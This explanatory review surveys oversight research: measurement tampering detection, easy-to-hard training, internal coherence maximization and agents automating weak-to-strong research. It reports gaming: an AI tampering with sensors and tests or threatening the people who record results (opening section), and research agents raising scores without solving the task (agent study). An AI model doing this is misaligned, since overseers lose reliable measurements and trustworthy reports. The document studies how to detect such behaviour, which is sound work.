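In 2023, Fabien Roger, who had tested CCS earlier that year, worked with colleagues on a related problem called measurement tampering detection. The supervisor has measurements, such as a camera feed or a set of software tests, that would be enough to judge an outcome if nobody interfered with them. An AI system might make the measurements look good by replacing the camera feed, disabling the tests or threatening the people who record the results. The goal is to detect when that has happened.

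In their experiments, a model learns to predict the measurements. The researchers then test whether probes or fine-tuned models can predict the real outcome after training on examples where the measurements were accurate.

Roger and his co-authors present this as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that is more likely to be solvable. A weak supervisor can make mistakes about almost anything, but here the measurements are wrong only when something has tampered with them. A model that predicts the measurements well may therefore process normal and tampered cases differently, and a detector could look for that difference.

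The SmartVault fits this description if its camera and other sensors would reveal any theft that didn't involve tampering. The popular belief that bats are blind doesn't fit, because people can hold it without any tampering. A solution would therefore cover some of the most dangerous cases but not ordinary human misconceptions.

The researchers acknowledged that they had no definition of tampering precise enough to settle which datasets have the right structure. One critic also argued that if training penalizes a fixed definition of tampering, a model may find a way to get the same benefit that the definition doesn't cover. Roger's side hoped that a model would represent tampering differently enough from ordinary success for a fixed detector to keep working.

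### Correct labels for easy questions only

Burns and colleagues also tried easy-to-hard generalization, which avoids a supervisor's mistakes by training only on questions that people can answer correctly. Wu and Sahai note that the main difference from weak-to-strong generalization is that a weak teacher gets some answers wrong.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared three versions of the same model on hard questions: one trained on easy examples, one trained on hard examples and one with no examples. They defined a score called supervision gap recovered (SGR):

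SGR = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

If a model gets 50 percent right without examples, 58 percent after easy ones and 60 percent after hard ones, its SGR is 8/10, or 80 percent. Unlike PGR, SGR measures how much training improved on what the strong model could already do.

With Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, SGR was usually between 70 and 100 percent on tasks that included school science, college-level science and mathematics, and trivia. Ten easy examples in the prompt were often enough, which suggests that they drew out knowledge the model already had rather than teaching it new skills. Easy examples could work better than hard ones if the hard ones had more labeling errors, for instance if 20 percent of the hard examples were mislabeled and 10 percent of the easy ones.

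Results got worse as the gap in difficulty widened. On college-level questions, SGR fell from 74 percent with eighth-grade examples to 57 percent with third-grade ones. Hase and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) later reported less encouraging results in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They rated questions from six benchmarks by how thousands of language models had answered them, and divided each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty. They then fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at nearby levels. When the training and test levels were far apart, models sometimes did worse than they had without fine-tuning.

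The two studies measured difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade, and Kordi and colleagues found that these often had little to do with how difficult questions are for models. A set of questions that people find easy may therefore include many that are hard for a model, which gives the model a wider range of training examples. For oversight, human difficulty matters more, because it determines which questions people can label. Kordi and colleagues also started from models that already followed instructions, which probably left less for fine-tuning to elicit.

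The type of model may matter too. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), models that write solutions to math problems did worse when they were trained on easy problems and tested on hard ones, or the reverse. But Kordi and colleagues note that the same research found better transfer in reward models, which only score solutions. That would help with oversight, since people could train a reward model on problems they understand and use it to supervise a system working on harder ones.

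Correct labels on easy questions remove the incentive to prefer a human simulator, but they don't rule one out. This is the weakness of the baseline plan in the ELK report.

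## The return of label-free training and its combination with weak supervision

In June 2025, eighteen months after "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", Burns again co-authored a paper on a method that uses no outside labels. By then he and Leike worked at Anthropic, and their co-authors included Fabien Roger, who had found weaknesses in CCS in 2023. In 2026, AI agents at Anthropic developed a weak-to-strong training method that included CCS.

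### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety there "has taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month, he announced that his new team at Anthropic would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research (Fortune, 2024). Burns joined Anthropic in December 2024, according to the LinkedIn profile that the technology reporter Hansen cites. He had left by April 2026, when the US government chose him to run its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and soon replaced him.

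Jiaxin Wen is the first author of the 2025 paper *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. The other authors include Burns, Leike, Roger and Peter Hase, who had led the research on easy training data for hard tasks. They all call label-free elicitation a special case of weak-to-strong generalization in which researchers ignore the weak human supervision altogether. Their method has no weak supervisor, so it shares an aim with weak-to-strong generalization more than a procedure, but the description shows that they saw label-free training as part of the same effort.

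### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) scores a whole set of labels at once, whereas CCS checks one statement against its negation. ICM then fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring set it finds.

To compute the part of the score called mutual predictability, the researchers take each example in turn, prompt the pretrained model with all the other examples and their labels, and record the probability it gives to that example's label. If all the labels follow one concept that the model understands, such as mathematical correctness, each label is easy to predict from the others.

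The rest of the score penalizes contradictions. Two different answers to the same math problem can't both be true, for instance, and reply A can't be better than reply B if B is also better than A. For a set *D* of examples *x* with labels *y*, the score is:

*U*(*D*) = *α* · *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

*P*(*D*) = sum over all examples of log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labeled examples)

*I*(*D*) is the number of contradictions, and *α* sets how much predictability counts against them.

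The paper illustrates this with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

(Unit tests are automatic checks on code, and hacking them means passing without solving the problem.) The probabilities in this table are invented, and *α* is 1:

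| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | *P*(*D*) | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −1.43 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −3.67 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |

Labeling everything true makes the labels very easy to predict, but it creates two contradictions. The labels "False, True, True, False" are consistent, but they favor honesty in one case and cheating in the other, so they don't follow any single idea of harmlessness.

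CCS can't distinguish the correct answers from their exact reversal, such as "True, False, True, False" when the correct answers are "False, True, False, True". ICM can tell them apart because its prompts contain words such as "harmless" and "True", and the model has learned from human text how people use them. ICM therefore relies on the model's understanding of human language, rather than on labels, to decide which set of answers is correct.

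In the experiments, *α* started at 50, and the researchers sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30. With *α* at 50, the correct labels in the example would score −21.1, lower than the −12.3 for calling everything true, so the penalty for contradictions would be too small to matter. The researchers found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so they also had the search repair the contradictions directly.

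### Searching for the labels

Two thousand true-or-false examples have 2^2000 possible sets of labels, far too many to try. ICM begins with a few examples, typically eight, labels them at random and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an example, usually an unlabeled one with a logical connection to an example that already has a label.
2. Give it the label that the model considers most likely, given the others.
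3. Where labels contradict each other, switch to the consistent combination with the best score.
4. Keep the new labels if the overall score has gone up. If it has gone down, keep them with probability exp(*Δ*/*T*), where *Δ* is the change in score and *T* is a number that shrinks as the search goes on.

With the paper's settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 percent chance of being accepted at the first step and a 2 percent chance after a thousand steps. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a set of labels that support one another but aren't the best available. The search can also return to examples it has already labeled. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, starting with only wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately.

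### Results against correct and human labels

The researchers tested ICM on Llama 3.1 models, using the version with 8 billion weights for math and the version with 70 billion for everything else. These are the accuracies, in percent, after training on labels from different sources, with CCS for comparison:

| Task | Answer key or human labels | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
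| Judging solutions to school math problems | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the better of two chat replies | 65.5 (human labels) | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Choosing which blog post a man wrote | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 | Not reported |

On the chat replies, ICM beat training on human labels. But each training label came from one person, while each test answer was the majority vote of four people. ICM therefore predicted a group's judgment better than a model trained on individual judgments did, which doesn't mean it was more correct than people.

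The blog task comes closer to the problem of supervising a superhuman model. Each example pairs a post by a man with a post by a woman, and the answer key uses the gender each blogger reported. Five hired annotators got only 60 percent of the test examples right, compared with about 80 percent for ICM. Prompting the model with human labels didn't bring out its full ability.

People were mostly unsure on this task, though, and nothing suggests that they shared a strong false belief that the model could have copied. The model's knowledge also came from human writing. The result shows that a label-free method can elicit an ability that the available supervisors lack, but not that it can elicit the truth when people are confidently wrong.

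The researchers also tested ICM's labels in prompts, where they worked substantially better than equally accurate labels with random errors. In the 2023 experiments, by contrast, students had learned more from labels with random errors than from a weak supervisor's labels. One difference is that ICM's errors come from the strong model itself, so the labels may still fit its understanding of the task. Random errors also have less chance to cancel out in a prompt than in a long training run.

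### An assistant trained without human labels

The largest test used Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers used ICM to label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, and trained a reward model on those labels. They trained a second reward model on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. They then used each reward model to train an assistant with 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

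Hundreds of long conversations don't fit into one prompt, so this test used a modified version of ICM. This version splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part, and uses that model to relabel the remaining part. Where labels contradict each other, the label with the highest confidence determines the others. Repeating this over the whole dataset makes the labels more predictable from one another.

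The two assistants did about equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from a reward model that Anthropic uses in production for Claude 4 Opus. If that model learned mostly from human preferences, as reward models usually do, the scores measure how well each assistant satisfies those preferences.

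*Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an earlier version of the experiment, which used Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that version, the label-free reward model beat its human-supervised counterpart on a standard benchmark. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the label-free reward model did worse on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels, though it beat one trained on 512. The method's usefulness therefore depends partly on how many good human labels developers can get.

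ICM's failure with the poems about the sun showed that people still have to say what they want. The researchers suggested that people could write down principles for an assistant, have ICM label which replies follow them, and then check that the model interpreted the principles as intended.

### How much simpler methods achieve

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including Roger, tried to find out which parts of ICM mattered. They tested simpler methods on the same tasks and measured how far each one closed the performance gap between the untrained model and a model trained on correct labels.

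A prompt with a few randomly labeled examples closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap to prompting with many correct labels. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so the examples must help by showing the model what the task is and how to answer. Bootstrapping, which puts a model's predictions into its next prompt as examples, helped further, and so did removing contradictions. Fine-tuning with a combination of bootstrapping and contradiction removal closed 91 to 99 percent of the gap to fine-tuning on correct labels.

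Matching the accuracy of models trained on correct labels is less impressive than it looks on these tasks, because with about 2,000 examples, such training mostly elicits what the model already knows. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000 examples for math and chat replies, training on correct labels raised accuracy by around 10 points. The simple label-free methods gained less or nothing, and some fell to near chance. The team didn't run ICM with that many examples.

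They also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code and settings. On the chat replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 percent, then fell to 46 percent before the search had labeled all 256 examples, and someone without the correct labels wouldn't know when to stop. On the blog task, the model scored about 75 percent without any examples in their runs, compared with about 65 in the original results, and correct labels raised this only to 78. The model may therefore have had much less ability left for ICM to elicit than the original comparison suggested.

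The result on TruthfulQA has a different problem. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule in that experiment used the answer key. For each question, the rule required two answers to receive the same label if their correct labels matched, and different labels if they didn't. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the dataset marks London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all as false answers. If the model labels London false, the rule requires it to label the other three false too. This matters for distinguishing truth from human opinion, because TruthfulQA was the only one of the four tasks built around popular misconceptions.

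Shrivastava and colleagues also tried a probe based on mutual predictability, and it performed about as well as CCS. They concluded that, for a probe, mutual predictability rewards a wide margin between the two groups of statements, much as the confidence term in CCS does.

### When the most coherent answers are true

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offered a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the probability that a model gives to the whole set, on a logarithmic scale:

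coherence = log *p*(*a*₁) + log *p*(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + log *p*(*a*₃ | *a*₁, *a*₂) + …

In Qiu and colleagues' measure, each answer *a* depends only on the ones before it, but in ICM each label depends on all the others, which can make a set of answers look better than it is. Suppose a model gives two related statements a 90 percent chance of both being true, a 9 percent chance of both being false, and a 0.5 percent chance for each mixed case. By Qiu and colleagues' measure, "both true" is ten times as likely as "both false". But given that one statement is false, the other is false with a probability of about 95 percent, so ICM's mutual predictability is high for both sets. Qiu and colleagues discuss a similar worry in philosophy about beliefs that are justified only by one another.

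Their main theorem concerns a learner with some correct labels and many unlabeled questions. The learner chooses the set of answers that best balances fitting the labels with being simple, where simple means probable under some prior distribution. Under the theorem, the prior closest to the process that generates the correct answers gives the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best prior available in practice.

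Leaving out small constants, a set of answers with probability *P* pays this penalty when there are *N* correct labels:

penalty = √(−log₂ *P* / *N*)

The formula shows how correct labels could offset the advantage of a coherent human opinion. Suppose that −log₂ *P* is 100 for the answers people would give and 110 for the true answers, which means that human opinion is more coherent according to the model. With 100 labels, the penalties are 1.00 and 1.05, so the true answers score better if they fit at least five more labels than the human answers do. With 10,000 labels, the penalties are 0.100 and 0.105, and the true answers need to fit 49 more, or about half a percent. The labels that make this difference have to come from questions that people get wrong, because both sets of answers fit the other labels equally well.

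Training without any labels rewards only coherence, and it favors human opinion. The theorem doesn't cover this case, and Qiu and colleagues connect it to purely label-free training through a conjecture. In their account, pretraining has already supplied the supervision. A model pretrained on human text is a good guide to the truth on questions where well-informed people write the truth, but there is no such reason to trust it on questions that everyone gets wrong.

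The consistency rules in ICM don't help with this, since people's opinions can satisfy them as well. "Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models", which introduced ICM, presented mutual predictability as an answer to the finding that many features pass CCS's logical test. Mutual predictability excludes arbitrary features, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, if the model can't infer the rule from examples. But a model that has read a lot of human writing can infer what a person with a given outlook would say about the next question. Shrivastava and colleagues warned that label-free methods may fail where human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong.

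### Tests with misleading features and rare cases

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues, again including Roger, tested label-free methods on data where something other than truth stood out. They used bootstrapped prompts in place of ICM, which requires more compute for similar accuracy.

The bootstrapped prompts, like most of the probes, sorted the political claims by leaning instead of factual accuracy. Coherence alone can't correct this mistake, because "left-wing" is as coherent a concept as "true".

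The exception was a group of methods that combined up to 256 directions in the model's activations instead of relying on the most prominent one. On a different dataset, made up of comments on news sites, the bootstrapped prompts did better than the other methods at following the instructions. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, the other methods often classified comments by toxicity instead. No method was reliable across all the tests.

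Some of the tests used unbalanced data, which is common in safety work. When every solution in the training data was correct, CCS did much worse than on balanced data, as expected given how it subtracts averages. But when every solution was wrong, CCS did as well or better, which surprised the researchers.

They also tested whether methods trained on data that was 99 or 100 percent safe could detect malicious sequences of computer commands. They scored each method by the probability that it would rate a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. None of the methods that learned from the unbalanced data scored above 0.75. A probe trained only on correctly labeled number comparisons scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model, but 0.67 with the smaller one.

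Canavan and colleagues then combined the two training signals, training a probe with CCS's loss on difficult, unlabeled questions and with correct labels on easy ones. They hoped the labels would rule out the wrong concepts. This sometimes helped but didn't reliably solve any of the problems. They were most concerned about failures nobody would notice, since people need label-free methods most where they have no correct answers to test them against.

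### AI agents work on weak supervision

In April 2026, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues published the study in which Claude agents searched for better ways to learn from weak labels. Wen had also been first author of the ICM paper, and two of the study's other authors, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had worked on the 2023 weak-to-strong paper.

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. The researchers tested students on data like the training data and on two other collections of replies, to see whether each method also worked on less familiar examples.

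The nine agents worked in parallel, each in a separate environment without the correct labels, and shared their findings on a forum. They reached their PGR of 0.97 after about 800 hours of combined work, which cost roughly $18,000. The best hand-tuned method reached 0.23.

The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though Anthropic reported that they still reached almost three times the human PGR. Detailed instructions about how to work made the results worse.

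Wen and colleagues then applied two of the methods to new tasks, adjusting their settings but not their design. The best method still helped on both mathematics and code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but hurt performance on code. This second method depended on the strong model's answers before any training, which were much less accurate for code.

The agents could submit unlimited predictions for scoring, so their scores partly reflect selection on the test data. Some agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem.

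### Correcting the weak labels

The method Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 treats each weak label as evidence that may be wrong. It estimates how often the weak model errs on examples of a given kind, then combines the label with the strong model's own prediction. In Anthropic's test, it improved the result by only half a point.

An invented example shows why this may have failed. Suppose the weak model is right 60 percent of the time on some kind of example, and it labels reply B as better. The strong model gives reply A a 70 percent chance of being better. Bayes's rule then gives:

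probability that A is better = (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

The strong model's prediction overrides the label. But if the strong model gives A only a 52 percent chance, the same calculation gives about 0.42, and the label is unchanged. When the strong model's preferences are this weak, as the base model's were on Anthropic's production data, the student keeps its supervisor's mistakes.

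Another of the agents' methods scored 0.75 by keeping only the half of the weak labels that best fit the strong model's representations. It favored labels that a simple probe could predict from the activations and labels that matched those of similar examples. This resembles ICM's mutual predictability, applied to labels from another source. The filter can remove random errors, because they don't match the labels of similar examples. But predictable human mistakes would pass, and might fit the representations better than the correct labels do.

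### CCS inside weak-to-strong training

One agent's method, which reached a PGR of 0.93, uses CCS to decide which weak labels to trust. The strong model reads each pair of replies in both orders, since "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. The method trains a CCS probe on the activations at each layer and keeps the layer whose probe has the lowest loss.

The method decides which of the probe's two groups is better by checking which one agrees more often with the weak labels. A weak supervisor is enough for this, as long as its labels and the probe are both right more than half the time.

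The method then compares the probe with the supervisor on every example. If they agree, the example's weight is the higher of their two confidences, and if they disagree, it is a small fraction of the lower one. For example, if the probe is 90 percent confident, the supervisor is 70 percent confident, and the fraction is a tenth, the weight is 0.9 when they agree and 0.07 when they don't. Agreement therefore makes the example about 13 times as likely to appear in training. The student then trains for one pass over the reweighted data, still using the weak model's labels.

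After that, the method stops using labels. It makes small random changes to some of the student's weights and keeps moving in the direction that improves this score, averaged over 200 unlabeled examples:

score = [1 − |*p* − (1 − *p*′)|] · |2*p* − 1|

*p* is the probability that the student gives to the first reply being better, and *p*′ is the probability it gives to the same statement when the replies swap places. The score rewards consistency and confidence, as the CCS loss does, but it applies to the student's answers and not to a probe. If reply A is actually better, some possible results are:

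| Student's behavior | *p* with A first | *p*′ with B first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A in both orders | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Prefers B in both orders | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Prefers whichever reply comes first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Has no preference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The score discourages indecision and a habit of choosing the first reply, but it doesn't distinguish the right preference from the wrong one. The weak labels therefore have to steer the student toward the right preferences before this stage begins. The method repeats the whole process 16 times from different random starting points and combines the answers, leaving out the most extreme.

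Wen and colleagues gave a single PGR for the complete method, so it is hard to tell how much CCS contributed. They noted that the agents usually tested the parts of their methods separately and had mostly removed those that didn't help. But in the ICM paper, CCS by itself had scored only 53 percent on a similar task with different models. The resampling, later training and averaging over 16 runs may account for much of the gain.

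Combining the two signals helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose the probe is right on 80 percent of examples and the weak labels on 70 percent. If their errors are independent, they agree on 62 percent of examples, and about 90 percent of those answers are correct. If the probe is wrong only where the labels are also wrong, they agree on 90 percent of examples, but only 78 percent of those answers are correct.

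If a CCS probe had learned "what a person would say", it would share a human supervisor's misconceptions, and the method would give extra weight to the examples they both got wrong. The experiment couldn't reveal this problem because its weak supervisor was a small model and its answer key for chat replies came from human preferences.
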